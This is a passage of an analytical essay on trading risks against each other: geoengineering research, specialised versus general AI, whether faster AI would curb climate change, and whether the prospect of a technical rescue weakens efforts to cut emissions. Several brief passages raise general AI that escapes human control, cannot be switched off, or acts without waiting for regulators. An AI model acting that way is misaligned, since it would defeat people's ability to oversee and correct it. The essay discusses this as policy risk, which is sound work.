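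The campaigners' main objection is political. In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, their reply to a United Nations working paper of May 2026, they ask who would control the planet's temperature and what people harmed as a result could do about it. They argue that no experiment can settle those questions, so more research "cannot make an ungovernable technology governable". They think that developers should have to prove the technology safe, and that precaution forbids justifying one speculative risk by pointing to another. If they are right, no risk trade involving aerosols is acceptable, however bad the warming. They see the dangers of warming as a reason to cut emissions.

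That answer would be more convincing if countries were cutting emissions fast enough. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), which presents the legal case for the campaign, begins by reporting that the UN climate conference in Antalya closed that November without agreeing on its main decision. The draft did not mention fossil fuels. An editorial on the other side is titled *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*. If both courses are dangerous, placing the burden of proof on only one decides the question in advance. The campaigners can fairly answer that countries unable to agree on fossil fuels are unlikely to share control over how much sunlight reaches the Earth.

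In *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, John Halstead argues for waiting because nobody is likely to use aerosols for about fifty years. They would affect the weather almost everywhere, so all the major powers would have to agree, and governments would blame the scheme for bad weather whether or not it was responsible. He expects agreement only when warming is hurting every region, probably at around 4°C. Before then, warming might give Russia, for example, more farmland and access to the Arctic. Even on the highest emissions scenario he considered, the world would not reach 4°C until about 2070.

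Research that started around the middle of the century would still have at least twenty years. Starting now could weaken mitigation, and it might uncover something worse than aerosols. David Keith has discussed particles that stay in the atmosphere much longer than sulphur and might bring on an ice age if someone kept releasing them. Halstead doubts that these particles would make a workable weapon but worries about discoveries nobody has thought of.

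Halstead's earlier view was more favourable to research. *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk* (2018) made a tentative case for studying the security problems. His later argument relies heavily on the forecast that nobody will deploy before 4°C. If several countries suffered disastrous heat at 2.5°C and decided to deploy, the research would not have been done. Reflective's first three phases would take ten to twenty-two years, so even if the forecast is right, twenty years leaves little room for delay. If universities and public funders waited while Stardust's investors did not, a private company would lead the field.

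Cicerone's proposal is compatible with the Arm the Future argument because he accepts that research should start now. The campaigners challenge the argument by denying that geoengineering is the lesser evil, since they count the political danger of controlling the climate as part of the harm. Halstead can grant that it might be the lesser evil one day, but he denies that research must start now for it to be available then.

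### Specialised AI and general AI

A specialised AI system does one kind of task and gives people an answer to use. A general system can do many kinds, and the most worrying ones can plan and act on their own. Specialised systems can make mistakes and criminals can misuse them, but a weather model will not try to escape human control. Someone who wants AI's benefits without the danger Hassabis fears could therefore speed up specialised systems and hold back general ones.

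This would still leave room for ambitious science. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from past weather records and forecasts the world's weather ten days ahead in under a minute. The company's GNoME proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals that might be stable enough to make, some of which could be useful in batteries. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes help researchers design vaccines.

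The benefits that AI leaders promise differ in how much they seem to need a general system:

| Benefit | What a specialised system can do | What a general system might add |
|---|---|---|
| Weather warnings | Forecast storms and heatwaves | Little |
| Power grids | Predict demand and wind, and recommend which plants to run | Plan and run the whole grid, at the risk of losing control of it |
| Batteries and superconductors | Pick promising materials for laboratories to test | Run the search from first idea to experiment |
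| Vaccines | Predict protein shapes and suggest designs | Respond to a new disease with less human help |
| Ageing | Look for drugs that act on known targets | Work out which targets matter when many causes interact |

For weather, grids and materials, people already know what they are looking for and can check whether a system has found it. A general system would mostly save researchers' time in these fields, which could be valuable but is a weaker reason to take a grave risk. Ageing is the best candidate for a problem that specialised systems could not solve, because scientists do not yet know which questions to ask of them. It also accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation. The case for hurrying general AI is therefore stronger for medicine than for climate change.

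### Whether anyone can speed up one without the other

Specialised and general AI use the same chips and many of the same methods, and their developers compete for the same engineers. A government that paid for better materials models might train people who then left to build general agents. A discovery about how to train one kind of system can also improve the other.

Specialised and general AI do overlap, but specialised projects can need much less hardware. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of its own AI chips, whereas companies fill enormous data centres to train leading general models. Buterin's soft pause on industrial hardware might therefore stop the largest training runs but let many specialised projects continue. Hastening protective technologies could also be worthwhile even if it slightly hastened dangerous ones, for example if funding brought better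 vaccines forward by five years and general AI by a month.

A harder problem is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive before the protective technologies do. The usual success story is solar power, where panel prices fall by about 20% each time total shipments double. But that progress took decades, and carbon dioxide emissions still reached a record in 2025. If AGI is only two or three years away, as Hassabis now expects, few new protective technologies will be ready in time unless someone also slows AGI. *Differential technology development* argues that hastening protective technologies can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is much more reassuring for harms such as scams than for an AI that people could not switch off.

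Sandberg's review of past bans suggests how hard slowing a dangerous technology would be. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rule. Leading AI models need huge data centres, but many companies and governments want the models, and no single authority controls all of those companies and governments. The models' software is also easy to copy, which is the same reason the US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Sandberg found no ban that worked perfectly, although an imperfect one could still allow years for safety work.

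Hastening protective technologies is easier than restraining dangerous ones. One developer who misjudges a dangerous technology can cause it to spread, even if all the others hold back. A single funder can likewise develop a useful protection while the rest hesitate. Sandberg adds that scientists fight cuts to their field but welcome new money, so politicians may find it easier to fund defences than to restrain anyone.

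Some protective tools can also help an attacker. Someone may learn from a model that designs vaccines how to design a virus that evades them. Researchers have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals, which Sandberg warns could be a biological danger. Funders can reduce the problem by preferring tools with little use in an attack, such as better screening of DNA orders or encryption that a quantum computer could not break. The tools also have to work in practice. In the 1960s the US government ordered locks for its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but the military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

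The objection that matters most to AI leaders is that general AI may itself be the best protection, in which case it should come before the other dangers. Sandberg takes this objection seriously but notes that people still dispute it and that superintelligence might create new dangers or fail to handle old ones.

Even if the argument is right, the work that would make such a system safe needs hastening most. Under the survival formula used earlier, with a 10% transition risk and other removable dangers of 0.1% a year, safety progress of 5% a year gives a best wait of 33 years and a total risk of about 5%. Doubling safety progress to 10% a year cuts the best wait to about 23 years and the total risk to about 3%, so faster safety work would also let people have the technology sooner. Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment relies on a similar hope that safety work can move quickly at the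 right moment.

### What a third option does to the lesser-evil argument

If protective technologies can provide most of the protection we need, we don't have to choose between catastrophe and a dangerous technology. An advocate of faster general AI then has to compare it with a world that puts similar money and talent into clean energy, specialised AI and vaccines, not with one that does nothing about climate change or disease. She has to show that the extra benefit of general AI is worth the extra danger.

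Even partial protection would make a difference. If nine-tenths of the other dangers in the same example had already been removed, with safety progress at 5% a year, the best wait would grow from 33 years to 78 and the total risk would fall to about 1%. Better medicine would also lengthen the best wait in Bostrom's person-affecting model, because people would lose less by waiting.

This option must be feasible, however. By Clark's test, someone who thinks politics is too broken to cut emissions cannot simply assume that governments will pay for defences and restrain AI companies. But part of the policy does not need governments. A laboratory can decide to put its best people on materials and vaccines, and Hassabis's laboratory built AlphaFold. He could reply that rivals will build general AI whatever his laboratory does. That may be true, but it would be just as good a reason to build general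 AI if the climate were stable.

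## Would faster AI avert the other catastrophe in time?

Hassabis's and Schmidt's arguments both depend on a forecast that AI will reduce other dangers soon enough to matter. If it doesn't, accelerating AI adds one danger without removing another. Some people defend the forecast by arguing that existing AI tools could cut emissions. Others predict that more advanced systems will invent new energy technology. The evidence for existing tools is better, but it gives almost no reason to accelerate AI.

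### What existing tools could save

*Green and intelligent*, a 2025 study by Stern, Romani and colleagues, estimates how far AI could cut emissions in three sectors that together produce nearly half the world's greenhouse gases. For each sector, it compares 2035 under countries' announced climate pledges with 2035 if people also used AI to spread cleaner products.

They assumed that a new product spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. How far it spreads depends on whether buyers can afford it, whether they like it and how easily they can get it. They rated each product on all three, judged how much AI would improve the ratings by 2035, and estimated the new market share from a curve based on the history of similar technologies. For electricity and vehicles, they also estimated gains in efficiency.

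| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Find proteins that make substitutes tastier and perhaps cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Help people share rides, improve batteries and choose sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
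| **Total** | | **3.2–5.4** |

The tonnes are of CO2-equivalent, which measures other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Stern and colleagues expected data centres to add 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes a year from all uses of AI. Subtracting the largest addition from the smallest saving still leaves a net cut of 1.6 billion tonnes.

Meat and dairy account for nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals. Without AI, substitutes would take 8–14% of the market by 2035. In the most optimistic case they would take up to half, which would be a remarkable change in diet within ten years.

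The estimate leaves out rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If AI makes car rides cheap enough, for example, some passengers will stop taking the train. It also omits AI's help to polluting industries, so it counts software that gets more power out of a wind farm but not software that finds more oil. Stern and colleagues replied that some rebounds could be beneficial, and that their total might be too low because it covers only three sectors. Outsiders cannot easily check the total because the underlying data are not public.

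The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gave a smaller estimate. Its 2025 *AI and climate change* said existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The estimate is smaller partly because the IEA counted only emissions from energy, which leaves out emissions from cows. The IEA also warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure that companies would adopt the tools widely, and that without such momentum the effect could be marginal. Its analysts, writing in RiEnergia, put the potential cut at around 5% of emissions and said this was much less than global climate goals require.

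In 2026, the IEA expected data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. It expected their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, slightly below the range that Stern and colleagues gave. Data centres are therefore a fairly small part of the climate problem, and letting them grow, as Schmidt is willing to do, would do less damage than his critics might fear.

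The possible benefits in the same report are also small. Well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers and businesses use. But the IEA estimates that any faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. The percentages measure slightly different things, but they are close enough that growth could cancel much of the saving.

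### Why these savings are no reason to hurry

Stern and colleagues considered AI only "in its current format and applications". If every company stopped training larger models tomorrow, grid operators could still install forecasting software and drivers could still share cars. The savings depend on people using existing tools and so cannot justify rushing to build frontier AI, the most capable general models.

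Most of the obstacles to using these tools are on the users' side. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. Data are scattered or private, and policies to open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption. Less than half of energy demand falls under any policy that promotes AI. Much equipment has no digital connection, and a more capable model would not put sensors in old transformers.

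Faster AI might ease the skills shortage, because a general agent that could clean up a utility's data and write its software would let the utility manage with fewer specialists. But present models already write software well, and a utility that has not adopted them may be no quicker to adopt their successors. Subsidised training for engineers would address the same shortage without adding to the danger from AI.

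The emissions and the savings also come largely from different uses of AI. According to the IEA, generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Specialised systems for grids and factories could therefore bring most of the climate benefit without most of the new data centres.

### What AI can now discover

An advocate of speed can concede all this and reply that the case for faster AI rests on future breakthroughs, not on today's tools. Hassabis was hoping for breakthroughs such as fusion power, and neither Stern and colleagues nor the IEA tried to count those.

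AI's research abilities have improved quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a score that combines many tests. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how difficult the tests were. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup. It also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

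The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's work when it revised its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. (This is Brendan Halstead, not the John Halstead who argued for delaying geoengineering research.) They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

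These forecasts could easily be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's earlier scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) put a similar milestone five years later. But even the later date is soon by the standards of energy policy.

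Most of the tests in METR's score have clear goals and checkable answers, and so does much theoretical work. A Stanford physicist recently used about 400 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the model GPT-6 Astra to produce a result in quantum gravity without having to build anything, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a digest of AI news. Energy research, by contrast, usually ends with an object that has to survive heat, corrosion and years of use, and even the fastest AI would have to wait to see whether it does.

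A battery project in China shows how fast AI can help improve a technology that already exists. The team was working on iron-chromium flow batteries, which store wind and solar power in tanks of liquid. In late 2025 it asked an AI agent designed for battery materials to search the scientific literature for something to add to the liquid. The agent ranked vitamin C first out of hundreds of thousands of substances. The researchers were sceptical, but their experiments showed that the vitamin keeps the dissolved metals in the right chemical state, so the battery performs well over a wider range of temperatures.

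According to 上观新闻's *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), storage stations in two provinces were using the new recipe by November 2026. It had raised their capacity by 5% and cut costs by 20%.

It took about a year to get from the computer's suggestion to a working power station, which is very quick. It helped that the batteries, the manufacturer and the customers already existed, and that the method for making vitamin C was well known. The agent was also specialised. The case is good evidence for using AI to work on batteries, but it does little to show that this work requires superintelligence.

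### What happens after the discovery

Fusion is a harder test because nobody has yet built a fusion power station for AI to improve. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is still assembling a machine called SPARC, which will use powerful magnets to hold gas so hot that its atomic nuclei fuse. The company is working with NVIDIA and Google DeepMind on an AI model of the machine. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, reports that the partners hope to predict a complete experiment in under 20 minutes, so that physicists can adjust the next experiment before running it.

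If the model works, it will save the physicists a good deal of trial and error, but it will do little to speed up the kind of work that has taken most of the time so far. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's own account, describes years of designing and testing magnets, with one successful large prototype in 2021 and another in 2024. By July 2026 SPARC was about 80% built, according to Fusion Energy Base, and the company's chief executive expected construction to finish in early to mid 2027.

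The first commercial plant would follow in the early 2030s if all goes well. Fortune (2026) gives its planned output as 400 megawatts, or about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year if it ran without a break. Supplying just the growth in data centres' demand that the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030 would take more than 130 such plants.

The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* found that energy inventions, from the car engine to the solar panel, took an average of more than 30 years to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach mass use. AI could greatly shorten the first period. For example, chemists have made fewer than 0.01% of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, and AI could help search the rest. But as the IEA pointed out in 2024, finding a promising material on a computer is less than half the task, because someone must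 then test it, work out how to manufacture it and persuade people to buy it.

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and cuts the 30 years to three. If mass use still takes another 20 years, the new technology will be widely used in 2050. If AI also halves those 20 years, the date is 2040. Either would be a historic achievement, but would come too late to prevent the warming of the 2030s.

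The world also has many inventions that it isn't using. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) tracks 640 energy technologies, of which about 115 are on sale but hardly used. Almost 80 of those had reached the market more than five years earlier. About 40% of the designs still in development had advanced since 2020, compared with only 20% of those already on the market. Unless something else changed, more inventions would add to the number going unused. Similarly, in Stern and colleagues' model, AI barely affected how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, because both are already cheap and popular.

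A believer in superintelligence will say that this history is a poor guide, because AI that could do every office job would also speed up what comes after discovery. It could design the factory, write the permit application and negotiate the contracts. Much of the delay in building a power plant is paperwork, so this might save years. A sufficiently good invention would also need less help from governments, just as batteries now need less than they once did.

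But most of the IEA's reasons for the delay have little to do with paperwork. Polluters gain little by buying equipment that captures carbon. Landlords won't pay for insulation that lowers only their tenants' bills. Grid regulators avoid new devices for fear of blackouts, and some towns may not want a nuclear reactor. AI could propose better laws for all of this, but governments would have to pass them, and the case for hurrying AI rests on the claim that governments will not act.

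AI that could rebuild the energy system without waiting for regulators or neighbours would be fast, but it would also be the kind of AI that people most fear losing control of. The vitamin C agent was much safer but achieved much less. An advocate of acceleration cannot estimate the benefits from the more powerful system and the risks from the safer one.

### What a year is worth

Even if AI would solve climate change completely, speeding it up is worth only the harm avoided by having the solution sooner. If AI arrives in 2027 instead of 2029, and the energy technology it develops therefore reaches mass use in 2050 instead of 2052, the world gains two extra years of using that technology.

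Burning fuel releases about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and climate scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the new technology ended all of those emissions overnight, having it those two years earlier would spare the world about 0.03°C of warming, and having it ten years earlier would spare about 0.16°C. These are upper limits, because countries will have cut some of their emissions by then anyway.

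Small differences in temperature can still kill many people when they affect the whole world for centuries. Suppose the extra 0.03°C would eventually kill ten million people. A 0.12% chance that AI kills everyone alive also amounts to about ten million expected deaths. Hurrying AI by two years for the sake of the climate would therefore make sense only if it raised the chance of extinction by less than 0.12 percentage points. The limit would be even lower for anyone who counts future generations. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly estimates that two years of safety research lower the risk by about two percentage points, some 16 times the 0.12-point limit.

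Disease makes a better case than climate change because it is already killing people at its full rate. If AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a two-year delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths, as many as would be expected from an extinction risk of about 0.75%. That is six times the limit for climate change but still less than the two percentage points. Bostrom's limits are much higher because he counts centuries added to each life rather than deaths. New medicines also need trials and factories, but usually fewer decades of construction than a new energy system.

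If AI progresses as rapidly as forecast, hurrying saves less time. If superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027 regardless, pushing harder can bring them forward by months at most. Someone who expects them in 2050 could hope to save decades, but would have trouble promising that they will arrive in time to prevent the warming of the next 25 years.

Companies and governments can still substantially change the length of a pause. Lifland and colleagues draw that conclusion from their own forecast. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An opponent of a five-year pause could fairly mention the climate, but the warming at stake would be about 0.08°C at current emissions.

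Some climate damage becomes inevitable long before it happens. An ice sheet may pass the point of no return many decades before most of it melts, and a technology that arrives after that point cannot bring it back. This is the best reason to think that a short delay might matter more than we would infer from the averages. But if a threshold is close enough for a short delay to matter, the new technology would have to spread across the world before we crossed it. The quickest way to cut emissions in the next few years is to install equipment that people can already buy.

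### Climate change, nuclear war and pandemics compared

The arithmetic so far covers only deaths, but a trade between risks to humanity's survival also requires an estimate of how likely each danger is to end humanity. Toby Ord estimated these probabilities in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers, so they exclude a collapse of civilisation that lasts only a few centuries.

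| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | How AI might lower it | How AI might raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Cheaper clean energy, better-run grids | More demand for energy, help for oil companies |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Better monitoring of treaties, fewer false alarms | Less time to decide, fear of a rival's lead in AI |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Faster vaccines, earlier detection | Help for people trying to make a dangerous virus |
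| AI itself | 1 in 10 | Help with safety research | Less time for safety research |

On these figures, climate change strongly justifies cutting emissions but only weakly justifies risking extinction. The three other dangers pose a combined risk of about 0.036% a year, nearly all of it from pandemics. Even if AI would eliminate all of that risk, the survival formula used earlier would give an optimal wait of about 53 years, assuming a 10% transition risk and safety progress of 5% a year.

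Such a number is very uncertain. Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgement, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. There is also no record of human extinctions to test them against. In a 2022 tournament, 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 experts estimated the same kinds of risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological threats less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its participants had seen little of what AI can now do.

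AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is the hardest to judge. Whether anyone fires the existing weapons depends mostly on a few leaders and what they believe about each other. AI might give those leaders better information. It might also frighten them into considering a first strike if they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence. The IEA reports that data centres have already been attacked in conflict zones. A race for AI would probably increase the risk of nuclear war before AI could reduce it.

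On Ord's figures, AI could remove the most risk by preventing pandemics, but experts have also tried to estimate how much pandemic risk it would add. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from 3% to about 14%.

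An epidemic of that size would be terrible but would not threaten civilisation, and the experts were guessing about an event with very few precedents. The more useful result is that they thought measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting what models will help with could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%. Developing the models faster leaves less time to set up those measures.

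Defenders take longer than attackers to put a discovery to use, which makes this worse. An attacker needs one working design and one laboratory, and could start soon after a capable model appeared. A defender who gets a vaccine design from the same model on the same day still has to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Unless the defences are already in place, developing such a model sooner brings the threat closer before the protection is ready.

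## Does the prospect of a technical rescue weaken other efforts?

A technology can change what people do long before it works. If governments expect artificial cooling in 2060 or AI-designed power stations in 2040, they may do less to cut emissions now, which would make the world hotter whether or not the technology arrives.

### How a rescue could bring on the emergency

Gardiner feared that research on aerosols could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Scientists might begin the research in case countries fail to cut emissions. Politicians might hear that a remedy may be on the way and postpone an unpopular carbon tax. If emissions stayed high and the emergency came, someone would have to use the aerosols. The people who called for the research would seem to have been right, and it would be hard to tell how much their preparations contributed to the failure they predicted.

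The prospect of a technical rescue could weaken efforts to cut emissions. Someone who hears that aerosols could cool the planet might fly more often or vote against a fuel tax. A government or company might delay its cuts, either because it believes in the rescue or because it wants an excuse. Economic planners might deliberately delay cuts because they count the future technology as a substitute.

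News of a drastic remedy could instead strengthen other efforts. People who learn that serious scientists are considering spraying sulphur into the stratosphere may conclude that warming is worse than they thought, much as a diabetic may start following his diet once his doctor mentions amputation. They may also dislike the idea so much that they do more to make it unnecessary.

### What people did when they heard about geoengineering

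In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk and colleagues gave German adults €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone read about climate change, and one group also read about the benefits and risks of aerosol injection.

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax costing the average person about $10 a month. Half of them first read a summary of solar geoengineering. The vote was hypothetical, so supporting the tax cost respondents nothing.

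In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) disguised their purpose by mixing a text on geoengineering with others on abortion and gene editing. They then recorded whether their American participants donated to a climate charity from money they had just earned.

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues had students play a game in groups of three. In each round, a player could spend up to 100 units of money on mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses. In one version, players could then also use geoengineering, which was free but could not prevent all the losses.

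| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Without geoengineering | With geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | 658 | Offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Cherry and colleagues, tax vote | 1,571 | Support for the carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | 2,284 | Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Cherry and colleagues, group game | 120 | Units spent on mitigation, out of 100 | 32.6 | 41.0 |

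None of these experiments found a significant fall in effort, but the evidence that geoengineering increases effort is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference in offset purchases could easily be chance. It became significant, at about 0.8 offsets (p = 0.011), only after Merk and colleagues adjusted for other answers, such as how effective people thought offsets were. They asked those questions after people had read about aerosols, so if the text changed the answers, adjusting for them could distort the comparison. They also left out nearly half of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly for finishing too quickly to have read the text properly.

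The carbon tax result has a similar weakness. The raw difference was not significant, and the adjusted one (3.5 percentage points, p = 0.040) controlled for opinions about the tax that people gave after reading about geoengineering. Support also rose only among people with egalitarian or community-minded outlooks, about 80% of whom supported the tax anyway. Among people with hierarchical or individualistic outlooks, fewer than half supported the tax, and reading about geoengineering made no clear difference.

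Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran the most careful test of how individuals respond. They registered their analysis in advance and found no significant effect on donations, clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax or plans to reduce emissions. They could rule out a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity, but only about 15% gave, so a five-point fall would have meant losing a third of the donors. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a collapse in support than against a modest decline.

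The effect also depends on how geoengineering is described. According to Cherry and colleagues, a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues found that geoengineering weakened support for emissions cuts when researchers presented it as a major solution. Christine Merk and the climate economist Gernot Wagner later tested different messages in a Facebook experiment that reached about 340,000 people. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner said that extreme messages could produce moral hazard or its opposite, but that "sensible descriptions" produced neither. A company that hopes to sell cooling might use more extreme messages.

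If reading about aerosols really did lead people in the offset experiment to buy more offsets, greater alarm about the climate was probably not the main reason. After reading, 42% said they were more alarmed and only 3% said they were less alarmed, but people whose alarm had not changed also bought more. The increase came from people who thought aerosols would be largely ineffective or who could not judge. Those who thought aerosols would work bought about as many offsets as people who had read nothing about them. Merk and colleagues inferred that buyers wanted to make aerosols unnecessary.

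### What the experiments show about governments

Merk and colleagues accepted that their results did not settle how politicians or interest groups would react. Someone deciding how to spend €10 has much less at stake than a coal company or a minister facing an election. But if voters do not relax when they hear about aerosols, a government that delays its emissions cuts cannot count on their approval.

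The group game comes closer to relations between countries, because each player's choice affected the others. Players wanted different amounts of cooling, but the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group, and too much cooling was costly. On average, groups cooled about 25% more than was best for them. A player who spent more on mitigation first could give the others less reason to cool too much. In the first five rounds, before one set of groups could use geoengineering, both sets spent almost the same on mitigation, so the later difference probably came from the new option.

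A country that feared that its neighbour would release aerosols might likewise cut emissions to give the neighbour less reason to do so. But countries can threaten and bargain with each other, while these students could not communicate and joined a new group every round. The game also had no equivalent of oil company owners, who profit from continued emissions.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, looked at what leaders expect of the public. Four "citizens" had to contribute enough money between them to prevent a disaster, while a fifth player, the "policymaker", decided whether to try geoengineering. Citizens contributed as much when the policymaker tried it as when she did not, but policymakers expected them to contribute less. Nearly all policymakers (99%) used geoengineering when it had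 a 90% chance of working, but only 39% did when it had a 10% chance, even though it cost nothing and could not backfire.

Fear of moral hazard can therefore do harm even when the public would not have relaxed its other efforts. The game is weaker evidence about real aerosols, because they could backfire, and a politician might hold back for that reason alone. In addition, members of the public played the policymakers, and they had no donors or party to please.

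Wagner doubted that public opinion was the main issue, telling Anthropocene Magazine that it mattered "a lot less than what vested interests want". In *The Hazard of Environmental Morality*, Wagner and Merk gave the example of Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had cited geoengineering as a reason to delay climate policy. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, on Wagner's website, calls the weakening of mitigation "clearly real".

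However, Gingrich might have opposed emissions cuts even if nobody had ever thought of aerosols, in which case geoengineering was an excuse for his opposition and not the cause. Better evidence would be a climate law that failed because legislators who had been ready to vote for it decided to wait for geoengineering.

### When slower cuts are the plan

The experiments looked for people who reduce their efforts when they should not. But Clark (2025) points out in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* that common arguments for aerosols imply governments *should* cut emissions more slowly.

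One such argument is that policies should reduce costs, and that aerosols could cheaply reduce the damage from past emissions. But if something prevents the extra emissions from doing harm, a slow energy transition also costs less than a fast one, because owners can keep their power stations until they wear out and miners have longer to retrain. So someone who only wants to minimise costs should use aerosols and also slow the transition.

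Economists get the same result from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare policies. William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known models, wrote in 1993 that geoengineering could lower the costs of both climate damage and mitigation. Clark calculates that in a 2018 model by Heutel and colleagues, adding solar geoengineering raised the best level of total emissions by about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Those emissions would add about 0.27°C of warming for the aerosols to mask, at 0.45°C for every thousand billion tonnes.

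Yet nearly everyone who writes about aerosols, including the economists, says that using them must not delay emissions cuts. Clark thinks people mean different things by "delay". Suppose the cheapest plan reaches zero emissions in 2050 without aerosols and in 2065 with them. A government that reaches zero in 2065 is on time by the second plan but 15 years late by the first. An economist and an environmentalist can therefore both condemn delay but disagree about whether that government is late.

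Appealing to fairness does not avoid the problem. If governments should use aerosols to protect the poor, they may also have reason to slow the transition, since poor people benefit from steel, cement and transport that still cause heavy emissions. Uncertainty about side effects does not give a lasting answer either, because it would no longer justify faster emissions cuts once research showed aerosols to be safe.

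Supporters of aerosols sometimes compare them to opioids: a patient with an injured back can take painkillers while physiotherapy treats the cause, and countries could use aerosols while they cut emissions. Clark observes that drug companies sold opioids as more than a temporary aid to recovery. In 1998 Purdue Pharma sent more than 15,000 doctors a video of a construction worker whose medication had let him return to his job. A patient who keeps doing the work that injured him needs the drug for longer, which benefits the company.

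In this comparison, people alive now are like the drug company because they would enjoy the cheaper transition, while later generations would have to keep up the cooling or remove the extra carbon. By one estimate Clark cites, removing 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air could take about 300 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world uses today. Even at that rate, removing the extra 600 billion tonnes would take 20 years. Clark compares this burden to addiction because it would divert energy and labour from schools, hospitals and other things people need.

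Clark objects to slowing the transition because of aerosols, but she does not conclude that nobody should research or use them. She is inclined to think that modellers should leave them out when they calculate the cheapest climate policy. An economist could reply that a slower transition has benefits, which Clark accepts, and that a finance minister will think of aerosols even if the model omits them. Modellers could instead publish the plans with and without aerosols side by side, and show what would happen if a country followed the slower plan and aerosols never became usable.

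### Whether moral hazard is a reason to reject a technology

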